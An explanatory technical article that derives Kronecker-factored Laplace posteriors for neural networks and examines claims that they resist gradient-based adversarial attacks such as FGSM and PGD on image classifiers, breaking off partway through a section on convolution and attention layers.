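# Kronecker-factored Laplace approximations and the robustness of neural networks to white-box attacks

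## What are a weight posterior and a white-box attack?

A Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty in a trained neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight. The Laplace approximation replaces these values with a bell-shaped probability distribution centered on them, which is wider in directions where the training data constrain the weights less. The network's prediction is then an average over this distribution. Kronecker factoring uses matrix algebra to make the distribution compact enough to store for a large network.

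A 2018 paper that combined Kronecker factorization with the Laplace approximation reported that the resulting networks made less confident predictions on unfamiliar data. It also reported better resistance to simple adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input meant to produce a wrong answer. Whether to rely on the method for that resistance depends on how well the approximate posterior describes the weights, how strong the attacks were, and what counts as resisting one.

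### From one set of weights to a distribution

Take a classifier with weights $\theta$ and a training set $D$ of inputs $x_n$ with labels $y_n$. For each input the network outputs a probability for every class. The *likelihood* $p(D\mid\theta)=\prod_n p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the labels that actually occurred. The *prior* $p(\theta)$ expresses which weights are plausible before any data come in. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same variance for every weight. The inverse of that variance is the *prior precision*, written $\delta$ here, and a large $\delta$ amounts to a strong preference for small weights. Bayes' rule combines likelihood and prior into the *posterior*, the probability distribution over the weights given the data:

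$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Laplace Redux* that the cross-entropy loss classifiers usually minimise is the negative log of the likelihood, and that weight decay, the common penalty on large weights, is the negative log of a Gaussian prior (up to a constant). Training with both is therefore already a search for the weights at which the posterior is highest. These are called the maximum a posteriori weights, $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, and the ordinary trained network is therefore called the *MAP network*.

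The Bayesian treatment departs from normal practice when it comes to predicting. Instead of running a new input $x_*$ through the MAP network alone, one averages the outputs of all possible networks, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\int p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

This is the *posterior predictive* average. MacKay (1992) argued in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* that a classifier should output this average, and offered a simple approximation that moderates the outputs of the most probable network.

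Neither integral has a closed form for a neural network, and the one for $p(D)$ becomes intractable in high dimensions (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*). Approximating it on a grid with ten values per weight would take $10^{100}$ evaluations for a network of only a hundred weights, and modern networks have millions or billions. The posterior also has many separate peaks, so a method that explores one region thoroughly may miss most of the others.

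Sampling avoids computing $p(D)$ but still has to explore the space of possible weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method, draws weights whose distribution gets closer to the true posterior the longer it runs. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used hundreds of tensor processing units, chips built for machine learning, to run it on modern networks. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) puts the method's practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights.

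### The Laplace approximation

A Laplace approximation gives up on the posterior as a whole and describes the neighbourhood of one peak. Write the regularised training loss as $\mathcal L(\theta)=-\log p(D\mid\theta)-\log p(\theta)$. Apart from a constant, this is the negative log of the posterior. Its second-order expansion around the MAP weights is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)\approx\mathcal L(\theta_{\text{MAP}})+(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}})^{\top}\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_{\text{MAP}})+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}})^{\top}H\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}}),$$

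where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal L$ with respect to the weights at $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the middle term drops out. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal L(\theta)}$, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N\big(\theta;\ \theta_{\text{MAP}},\ H^{-1}\big),\qquad H=\delta I+\sum_n\nabla^2_\theta\big[-\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)\big]_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}} .$$

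The troublesome constant $p(D)$ is no longer an obstacle, because the normalising constant of a Gaussian is a known formula. High curvature means that a small move in the weights raises the loss steeply, so the posterior is narrow there, and low curvature means it is wide. The construction needs $H$ to be positive definite, which fails if training stopped at a saddle point. (A reader who checks the formula against Daxberger and colleagues will find a minus sign in front of their inverse Hessian. It is a slip, since at a minimum of the loss the curvature is positive and a variance has to be positive too.)

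The Laplace approximation builds on a method for approximating integrals that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in 1774, according to *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026). David MacKay introduced its use for neural networks. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) describes a Bayesian scheme that puts error bars on a network's weights and outputs.

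A model with one weight $w$ is enough to see the approximation work. Let it give class 1 the probability $\sigma(wx)$, where $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the logistic function, and set the prior precision to 1. Suppose the training set has ten examples, all with $x=1$, of which eight belong to class 1 and two to class 0. The regularised loss is then

$$\mathcal L(w)=-8\log\sigma(w)-2\log\big(1-\sigma(w)\big)+\tfrac12w^2 .$$

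Its derivative, $10\,\sigma(w)-8+w$, is zero at $w_{\text{MAP}}\approx0.897$. The second derivative there is $10\,\sigma(1-\sigma)+1\approx3.06$, with 2.06 from the data and 1 from the prior. So the Laplace posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0.897, variance $1/3.06\approx0.327$ and standard deviation 0.57. With a hundred examples in the same proportion, the MAP weight would be about 1.31 and the standard deviation would fall to 0.24.

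At $x=1$, where the data are, the MAP model gives class 1 a probability of 0.71 and the average over the Gaussian gives 0.70. At $x=4$, far outside the training data, the MAP model gives 0.97 and the average gives 0.89. The method is attractive because averaging lowers confidence as inputs move away from the training data. It never changes the predicted class in this small model, because the Gaussian is symmetric around a positive mean, which keeps the average above one half. In a deep network, averaging may or may not change the class, but the example shows that it can soften probabilities without changing decisions.

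The Gaussian is also only roughly right. In this example, the exact posterior has 17% of its peak height two standard deviations above the peak and about 12% two below it, while the Gaussian has 13.5% at both points. This error is mild, but the mismatch can be much larger for a deep network, since a Gaussian around one peak leaves out all the others. The size of $H$ is also a practical difficulty. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so there are a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

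### Two kinds of uncertainty in one number

Once a network's output is an average over many weight settings, its uncertainty has two possible origins. The standard overall measure is entropy, $\mathcal H[p]=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the *predictive entropy*, and it splits exactly into two parts:

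$$\mathcal H\big[\mathbb E_\theta\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]\;=\;\mathbb E_\theta\,\mathcal H\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]\;+\;\mathcal I(y;\theta\mid x,D).$$

$\mathbb E_\theta\,\mathcal H$ is the *expected entropy*, which measures how undecided individual networks drawn from the posterior are, on average. It represents noise or ambiguity in the data. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a coin toss, where the best possible prediction is fifty-fifty however many tosses the model has seen. $\mathcal I$ is the *mutual information* between the label and the weights. It measures how much the individual networks disagree with one another or, equivalently, how much learning the true label would tell us about the weights. More relevant training data would reduce it.

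Suppose every network drawn from the posterior assigns probability one half to each of two classes. The predictive entropy is then 1 bit, all of which is expected entropy. If instead half the networks are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, the averaged prediction and the predictive entropy are the same, but the entropy is all mutual information. A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 should resemble the first case, while an image unlike anything in the training set should resemble the second.

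### Adversarial examples and how to find them

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err although a human would still take it for a valid input. To make this measurable, researchers fix a *perturbation size* $\varepsilon$ and allow any change $\eta$ to the input $x$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. For images, they usually measure the change with the maximum norm, $\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$, which means that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. Attacks on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, often use far larger values of $\varepsilon$, such as 0.25, because the pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the altered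 digits.

Within that limit the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss on the true label $y$ the most:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on this single example. The weights stay fixed and the input varies, the reverse of training. The relevant slope is therefore the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x\ell$, and it should not be confused with the curvature $H$, which concerns changes in the weights.

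The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, solves this problem as if the loss were linear in the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues motivate it with a linear score $w^{\top}x$ over $n$ pixels with average weight magnitude $m$. Moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon mn$, which grows with the number of pixels even though the change per pixel stays the same. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, $m=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the score rises by 3.9, enough to raise a logistic classifier's confidence in a class from 12% to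 87%. FGSM finds the worst change exactly for logistic regression but only approximates it for deep networks. The approximation is still damaging. At $\varepsilon=0.25$ on MNIST, it made one multilayer network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Such high confidence is a problem for any defence that relies on the network being uncertain about altered images.

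Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. FGSM is PGD with a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at similar loss values, with no outliers. So they conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

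The usual score is *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated $\varepsilon$. Any measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed a perturbation that works. This matters most when a defence inadvertently makes gradients tiny or misleading. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) stress in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that gradient attacks can then fail even though just as many adversarial examples still exist. A high score against FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

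### What the attacker knows

A robustness claim also needs a *threat model*, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The perturbation size describes the attacker's capabilities. A *white-box* attacker knows the model completely, including its architecture and weights, while a *black-box* attacker sees only its outputs. Wiyatno and colleagues regard black-box access as more realistic, but they want white-box tests because those measure the worst case. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly says the white-box setting is popular because it permits the strongest attacks, and so the most accurate estimate of how well a defence works.

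If the defender draws fresh weights from the posterior for every prediction, even an attacker with complete knowledge of the model cannot know those draws in advance. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret as long as the distribution behind it is public. A white-box attacker of a Laplace network therefore knows the architecture, the MAP weights and the covariance, and can draw as many weight samples as they like. Keeping the defender's draws secret gives little protection if the defender averages over many of them, because the attacker's own average will be nearly the same and the attacker can target that instead.

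### Three goals

Claims that Bayesian networks are "robust" have run together three different achievements, which Feng and colleagues test separately.

One way a network can respond well to an attack is to keep predicting the right label, so that it still classifies an attacked image of a 3 as a 3. Robust accuracy measures how often this happens. It doesn't depend on the network's confidence, so a correct answer at 40% confidence counts as much as one at 99%.

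Another is to notice the attack. The network may then get the label wrong, provided its uncertainty is high enough for the system to withhold the answer. The designer picks a threshold and rejects every input whose predictive entropy exceeds it, including some ordinary inputs. However, Smith and Gal observe that pushing up the probability of a wrong class tends to lower the predictive entropy. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so it must also be low whenever the averaged prediction is confident. They still favoured mutual information as a detector, because predictive entropy also flags images that are merely ambiguous, and because they hypothesised that adversarial images lie away from natural ones, where the individual networks should disagree. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), however, measures of model uncertainty, which include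 mutual information, distinguished attacked images from originals less well than measures of total or data uncertainty did. Detecting attacks is also not an easy substitute for classifying attacked inputs correctly. Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Florian Tramèr that a good detector can be converted into a robust classifier, though the conversion takes a great deal of computation, and they conclude that claims of detection and claims of robust classification deserve equal scrutiny.

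The remaining goal, which involves no attacker, is for the network to report high uncertainty on images that belong to none of its classes. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits should be uncertain about an unaltered photograph of a shoe. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution data, or speak of semantic shift. One would expect a Laplace posterior to help here, for the reason shown in the one-weight example at $x=4$. This goal concerns average performance, which can be estimated from a few hundred or thousand unfamiliar images. The two goals that involve an attacker depend instead on the worst point within $\varepsilon$ of each image, which the attacker searches for and random sampling will almost never find, so a network can be suitably unsure about nearly every shoe and still be confidently wrong about a 3 with slightly altered pixels.

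## How does Kronecker factoring make the posterior computable?

A Laplace posterior requires the inverse of the Hessian, and inverting this matrix is even harder than storing it because the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or KFAC, is a substitute for the Hessian that is small enough to store and easy to invert. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, developed it to speed up training, where curvature helps an optimiser choose its steps. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, used it as the curvature in a Laplace approximation around an already trained network, which gives a *KF-Laplace* posterior. This method requires no change to training, so anyone with a trained network and its training data can use it.

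KFAC approximates the Hessian compactly by discarding parts of it in stages, and the quality of the posterior depends on what each stage discards.

### From the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix

Write $f(x,\theta)$ for the network's outputs before the softmax turns them into probabilities, and $\ell_n$ for the loss on training example $n$. The weights affect the loss only through $f$, so differentiating twice with the chain rule gives two terms:

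$$\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell_n \;=\; J_n^{\top}\Lambda_n J_n\;+\;\sum_c \frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial f_c}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_c(x_n,\theta).$$

$J_n$ contains the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and $\Lambda_n$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The *generalised Gauss-Newton matrix* (GGN) keeps the first term and drops the second, which contains the network's second derivatives and is infeasible to compute. For a softmax classifier with probability vector $p$, $\Lambda_n=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$. This matrix is positive semidefinite, so the GGN is too. Adding a positive prior precision therefore always yields a valid covariance, even if training stopped at a saddle point.

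The dropped term vanishes if the network predicts every training label perfectly, or if its outputs are linear in the weights. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, regard perfect prediction as unrealistic and a sign of overfitting. They therefore interpret the GGN as the curvature of a different model, the network's first-order expansion around the MAP weights, which affects how one should make predictions.

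Replacing the Hessian with the GGN often loses less curvature information than it seems to. Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017) show in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* that in networks with piecewise linear units, such as the ReLU $\max(s,0)$, the two matrices agree exactly for any two weights in the same layer, wherever the derivatives exist. In these networks, the term that the GGN drops matters only for pairs of weights in different layers, which KFAC discards anyway.

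Martens and Grosse start from the *Fisher matrix* instead. This matrix is the average product of the loss gradient with its transpose, using labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. In *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) explain that it equals the GGN for cross-entropy and squared error. They warn against confusing it with the *empirical Fisher*, which uses the true training labels and takes less computation.

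The empirical Fisher can be much smaller than the GGN, even for a single logistic output. Suppose the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.99. The GGN curvature with respect to the output is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$. The squared gradient is 0.0001 if the label is 1 and 0.9801 if it is 0, and weighting these by the network's probabilities gives 0.0099 again. But the empirical Fisher uses only the training label, so if that label is 1, its value is 0.0001, about a hundredth of the GGN value. On a training set full of such examples, the empirical Fisher would give a much wider posterior than the GGN.

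### One block per layer

The GGN is as large as the Hessian, so KFAC sets to zero every entry for a pair of weights in different layers, leaving one square block per layer. This makes the weights of different layers independent in the posterior.

The weights of different layers are not independent in a real network. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, so changes in one layer can offset changes in the next without affecting the likelihood. An approximation that treats the layers as independent cannot represent this relationship.

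Martens and Grosse tested the block-diagonal approximation on a small classifier with four hidden layers of 20 units, partly trained on shrunken MNIST digits. The Fisher matrix was far from block-diagonal, but its inverse was much closer, with its large entries mostly within layers and between neighbouring ones. This is encouraging for Laplace approximations, which use the inverse as the posterior covariance. However, they added a regularising term to the curvature before inverting it, and results from such a small network are weak evidence about large ones.

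A single block can still be far too big. A layer with 1,200 inputs and 1,200 outputs has 1.44 million weights, so its block has $1{,}440{,}000^2$ entries, or about 2.07 trillion. At four bytes each, they would fill 8.3 terabytes.

### A mean of products becomes a product of means

The blocks have a structure that makes them compressible. Let $a$ be the vector of activations entering a layer and $W$ its weight matrix, so that the layer computes $s=Wa$ before applying its nonlinearity. (Appending a constant 1 to $a$ takes care of the biases.) The weights influence the loss only through $s$, and $s$ is linear in $W$. For one training example, the curvature between the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ and the weight from input $l$ to output $k$ is therefore

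$$a_j\,a_l\,[B_n]_{ik},$$

where $B_n$ is the Gauss-Newton curvature of the loss with respect to $s$. One part depends only on what enters the layer, the other only on how sensitive the loss is to what leaves it. In matrix form this is a *Kronecker product*. $A\otimes B$ is the large matrix obtained by replacing each entry $A_{jl}$ with the whole block $A_{jl}B$. With the columns of $W$ stacked into one long vector, the layer's block for example $n$ is exactly

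$$a_na_n^{\top}\otimes B_n .$$

The trouble comes with the next training example. A sum of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product, so the compact form disappears as soon as one adds up the data. KFAC restores it by averaging the two parts separately:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_na_n^{\top}\otimes B_n\;\approx\; N\,\bar A\otimes\bar B,\qquad \bar A=\frac1N\sum_n a_na_n^{\top},\quad \bar B=\frac1N\sum_n B_n .$$

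The mean of a product equals the product of the means when the two quantities are uncorrelated, so KFAC assumes that, across the training set, a layer's inputs are unrelated to the sensitivity of the loss to the layer's outputs. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact. It is exact for a deep network with no nonlinearities and a squared-error loss, an unrealistic case that *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) uses as a benchmark. In that case $B_n$ is the same for every example, so it cannot correlate with the layer's inputs.

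Martens and Grosse also derive the error. Write $g$ for the gradient with respect to $s$ when the label comes from the network's own prediction. The error in the entry above, per example, is

$$\kappa(a_j,a_l,g_i,g_k)+\mathbb E[a_j]\,\kappa(a_l,g_i,g_k)+\mathbb E[a_l]\,\kappa(a_j,g_i,g_k),$$

where each $\kappa$ is a cumulant, a measure of the interaction among three or four variables that their means and covariances do not explain. All these terms are zero if activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian. On the small MNIST classifier, the total error over the middle four layers was 2,894, and the upper bound computed from the cumulants was 4,135. The formula therefore predicts the size of the error fairly well, but nothing in the argument guarantees that the cumulants stay small in another network.

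Computing $\bar A$ takes an ordinary forward pass. For $\bar B$ there is a choice. Botev and colleagues work backwards from the output, where $B_n=\Lambda_n$, with the recursion

$$B_n^{(l)}=D_n^{(l)}\,W^{(l+1)\top}\,B_n^{(l+1)}\,W^{(l+1)}\,D_n^{(l)},$$

in which $D_n^{(l)}$ is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of layer $l$'s nonlinearities. With few classes, they can carry one vector per class back through the network for each example and obtain $\bar B$ exactly. With many outputs they average the matrix at each layer before passing it on, which adds another approximation. Martens and Grosse instead draw a random label for each example from the network's prediction and backpropagate its gradient. They found one such pass enough for a good estimate.

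### The matrix normal posterior

Suppose that the two factors already include the data count and the prior, and call them $A$ and $B$. The layer's precision matrix is then $A\otimes B$. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so the covariance is $A^{-1}\otimes B^{-1}$. A Gaussian with this covariance is a *matrix normal* distribution,

$$W\sim\mathcal{MN}\big(W_{\text{MAP}},\;B^{-1},\;A^{-1}\big),\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(W_{ij},W_{kl})=[B^{-1}]_{ik}\,[A^{-1}]_{jl}.$$

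$B^{-1}$ describes how the rows of the weight matrix vary together, and $A^{-1}$ describes how the columns vary together. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) argue in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* that this form captures the most important interactions, those within a layer.

To draw a weight matrix from the posterior, one first computes a Cholesky factor of each covariance, meaning a lower-triangular matrix whose product with its own transpose gives the covariance back:

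$$B^{-1}=L_BL_B^{\top},\qquad A^{-1}=L_AL_A^{\top}.$$

Then one fills a matrix $Z$ of the same shape as $W$ with independent standard normal numbers and sets

$$W=W_{\text{MAP}}+L_B\,Z\,L_A^{\top}.$$

Left-multiplying by $L_B$ gives the rows the correct correlations, and right-multiplying by $L_A^{\top}$ does the same for the columns. Further draws can reuse the Cholesky factors, so each needs only new random numbers and two matrix multiplications per layer.

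For the layer with 1,200 inputs and 1,200 outputs, each factor is a $1{,}200\times1{,}200$ matrix. Together the factors have 2.88 million entries and take up 11.5 megabytes. That is twice the memory of the weights, but 720,000 times less than the full block. Inverting the full block would take about $3\times10^{18}$ operations, while inverting the two factors takes a few billion. In the conference version of the paper on forgetting, Ritter and colleagues say that computing the factors takes roughly as much work as one extra training epoch, a single pass through the training data.

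The matrix normal form also shows why one might expect more uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. If a new input produces the activation vector $a_*$, and the earlier layers are held fixed, the covariance of the layer's output $Wa_*$ is

$$\big(a_*^{\top}A^{-1}a_*\big)\,B^{-1}.$$

The number in front is small when $a_*$ points in a direction that was strongly active throughout training, and large when it points in a direction that was rarely active. An input that activates the layer in an unusual way therefore makes the layer's output more uncertain, but only to the extent that $A$ and $B$ describe the true curvature.

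### Two data points that break the factoring

Take a layer with two inputs and one output, and two training examples. One has activations $(1,0)$ and an output gradient of 2. The other has activations $(0,1)$ and an output gradient of 0, so small changes in the layer's output do not affect its loss at all. With a single output, $B_n$ is just the squared gradient. The exact curvature is

$$4\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+0\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

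For KFAC, the average activation product is $\bar A=\operatorname{diag}(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and the average squared gradient is $\bar B=2$. With $N=2$, the approximate curvature is $2\times2\times\operatorname{diag}(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)=\operatorname{diag}(2,2)$. KFAC spreads the curvature evenly over the two weights because averaging the two separately loses the information about which activations came with which gradient.

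With a prior precision of 1, the exact Laplace variances are $1/(4+1)=0.2$ and $1/(0+1)=1$. The data constrain only the first weight, so the second keeps its full prior variance. KFAC gives both weights a variance of $1/(2+1)\approx0.33$, which is too large for the first weight and only a third of the exact value for the second. An unfamiliar input that activated only the second unit would get a standard deviation of 0.58 at the layer's output instead of 1.

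The correlation in this example is plausible in real networks, although the example is designed to make the method fail and the averages in real layers are over many thousands of points. A confident softmax prediction makes $\Lambda_n$, and therefore $B_n$, nearly zero. If the easily classified images in a training set activate different units from the ambiguous ones, then activations and sensitivity are correlated, contrary to KFAC's assumption.

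### Adding the prior to the factors

The calculation above multiplied the factors first and then added the prior precision, as Bayes' rule requires. For a whole layer, the precision is then $N\bar A\otimes\bar B+\delta I$. This is a sum of two Kronecker products, so it can no longer be inverted by inverting each factor separately. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) notes the same obstacle in optimisation, where weight decay adds a multiple of the identity.

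Martens and Grosse avoided it by adding a part of the term to each factor. Ritter and colleagues build their posterior in this way, dividing both the data count and the prior precision evenly between the factors:

$$\big(\sqrt N\,\bar A+\sqrt\delta\,I\big)\otimes\big(\sqrt N\,\bar B+\sqrt\delta\,I\big).$$

Multiplying this out gives the intended $N\bar A\otimes\bar B+\delta I$ and two further terms,

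$$\sqrt{N\delta}\;\big(\bar A\otimes I+I\otimes\bar B\big),$$

which correspond to nothing in the data or the prior. Neither can be negative in any direction, so for a given $\delta$ this shortcut can only make the posterior narrower.

In the two-point example, the first factor becomes $\sqrt2\times\tfrac12+1\approx1.71$ for each weight and the other factor becomes $\sqrt2\times2+1\approx3.83$. Their product, the precision of each weight, is about 6.54, so both variances fall to 0.15. The approximated data curvature contributes 2 to that precision, the prior contributes 1, and the extra terms contribute 3.54, more than the data and the prior combined. The data carry no information about one of the weights, so its variance should be 1, but it is now smaller than the variance the well-determined weight should have.

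Martens and Grosse divide the prior less evenly, adding $\pi\sqrt\delta\,I$ to one factor and $\tfrac1\pi\sqrt\delta\,I$ to the other. They choose $\pi$ to keep a bound on the extra terms small. In the example, this lowers the precision to 5.83 and raises the variance to 0.17, a slight improvement.

The shortcut can be avoided by using the eigendecompositions of the factors, $\bar A=U_A\operatorname{diag}(\alpha)U_A^{\top}$ and $\bar B=U_B\operatorname{diag}(\beta)U_B^{\top}$. The matrix $N\bar A\otimes\bar B+\delta I$ then has eigenvectors $U_A\otimes U_B$ and eigenvalues $N\alpha_j\beta_i+\delta$. To draw a sample, one divides each entry $Z_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{N\alpha_j\beta_i+\delta}$, then multiplies the result by $U_B$ on the left and $U_A^{\top}$ on the right. The distribution is still Gaussian but no longer matrix normal, and sampling requires two eigendecompositions per layer instead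 of two Cholesky factorisations. Immer and colleagues combine the terms exactly in this way.

The two versions differ most in the directions that matter for unfamiliar data. Some corner pixels of MNIST are black in every training image, so $\alpha_j=0$ for the weights connected to them. The exact version leaves these weights at their prior variance, $1/\delta$. In the factored version their precision is $\delta+\sqrt{N\delta}\,\beta_i$, which can be many times larger if the loss is sensitive to the layer's outputs. Practitioners tune $\delta$, and a smaller value can widen the posterior again overall, but no single value can correct a distortion that varies by direction.

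Martens and Grosse report that in optimisation the factored version often works better than the exact one, for reasons they call "somewhat mysterious". This doesn't justify using it in a posterior, because an optimiser uses the curvature to choose a step, and somewhat too much curvature only makes the step shorter. In a Laplace approximation, the curvature is itself the estimate of uncertainty. In their paper on forgetting, Ritter and colleagues say that sampling from the posterior had required adding a multiple of the identity, which they call an "ad-hoc regularizer".

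### What the alternatives discard

KFAC competes with cheaper and more careful approximations. The table gives the storage for a hidden layer with 1,200 inputs and 1,200 outputs.

| Curvature | What it keeps | What it discards | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full block | Every interaction within the layer | Interactions between layers | 2.07 trillion |
| Diagonal | Each weight's own curvature | Every interaction between weights | 1.44 million |
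| KFAC | Average input and output structure | Which activations occurred with which output sensitivities | 2.88 million |
| Eigenvalue-corrected KFAC | KFAC's directions, with the exact curvature along each | Interactions between those directions | 4.32 million |
| Last-layer | Curvature of the final layer only | All uncertainty about earlier weights | None for a hidden layer |

The diagonal version is exact in the two-point example because the true curvature there is diagonal. It fails in the much more common case where two inputs are active together. For example, suppose a single data point has activations $(1,1)$ and an output gradient of 2. It constrains the sum of the two weights but not their difference, since raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. With a prior precision of 1, the exact variance is $1/9$ in the direction of the sum and 1 in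 the direction of the difference. The diagonal version gives 0.2 in both. KFAC with the prior added exactly gives the correct variances, as it always does for a layer's block when there is only one data point.

Neighbouring pixels and related features are often active together, so KFAC should do better than a diagonal approximation on real networks. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) cites earlier work that found that KFAC fits the shape of the loss more accurately. Ritter and colleagues compared the two approximations on a sequence of 50 tasks, each using MNIST with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. The posterior after each task became the prior for the next, so a good posterior would protect the weights that earlier tasks depended on. With KFAC, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units kept an average accuracy of over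 90% across all 50 tasks, close to that of a network trained on all the tasks at once. The diagonal version did worse on the first task, on the latest task and on average, at every setting they showed.

They also multiplied the data curvature by an adjustable constant, whose best value should be near 1 if the Gaussian has the right width. The best value for KFAC was 3, so the factored posterior was too wide for this purpose, although it was the better of the two. The experiment measures how well a posterior preserves old knowledge, which is only indirect evidence of how good its predictions are.

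Eigenvalue-corrected KFAC, which Dangel and colleagues mention as a common extension, corrects part of the error caused by averaging the factors separately. It keeps the eigenvectors $U_A\otimes U_B$ but replaces each product $N\alpha_j\beta_i$ with the data's curvature along that direction, which requires storing one more number per weight. KFAC is also diagonal in these directions, so the corrected matrix is never further from the exact block than KFAC's matrix is, measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. In the two-point example, the correction along the coordinate axes recovers $\operatorname{diag}(4,0)$. However, the eigenvalues of $\bar A$ are tied in that example, so software could return a rotated pair of directions for which the correction does nothing. Slightly unequal activations would break the tie.

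A last-layer approximation fixes all the weights before the final layer and places a Gaussian only on the weights that turn the last features into class scores. With 1,200 features and ten classes, there are 12,000 such weights. Their full covariance has 144 million entries, which is few enough to handle without Kronecker factoring. The drawback is that the approximation ignores uncertainty in the earlier weights, and therefore in the features. If an odd image produces the same final features as an ordinary one, both get the same prediction and the same uncertainty.

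### Convolutions and attention

The derivation assumed that each weight acts once per input. In a convolution layer, though, the same small filter acts at every position of an image, and in a transformer, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values act on every token (a piece of text or a patch of an image). Eschenhagen and colleagues treat both as a linear layer applied to $R$ positions with shared weights. For a convolution, each row of the input matrix is one of the image's overlapping patches. A $3\times3$ filter with 64 input and 64 output channels then has $64\times9=576$ inputs and 64 outputs. Its two factors have about 336,000 entries in total, compared with 1.36 billion for the full block.

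When a layer shares its weights across positions, the exact Kronecker form no longer holds for a single example. Let $a_r$ be the activations at position $r$, and $b_r$ the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the layer's output at that position. The derivative with respect to the weights is a sum over positions, $\sum_r a_r\otimes b_r$, and multiplying it by its transpose produces a term for every pair of positions. Eschenhagen and colleagues distinguish two ways to recover a single Kronecker product.

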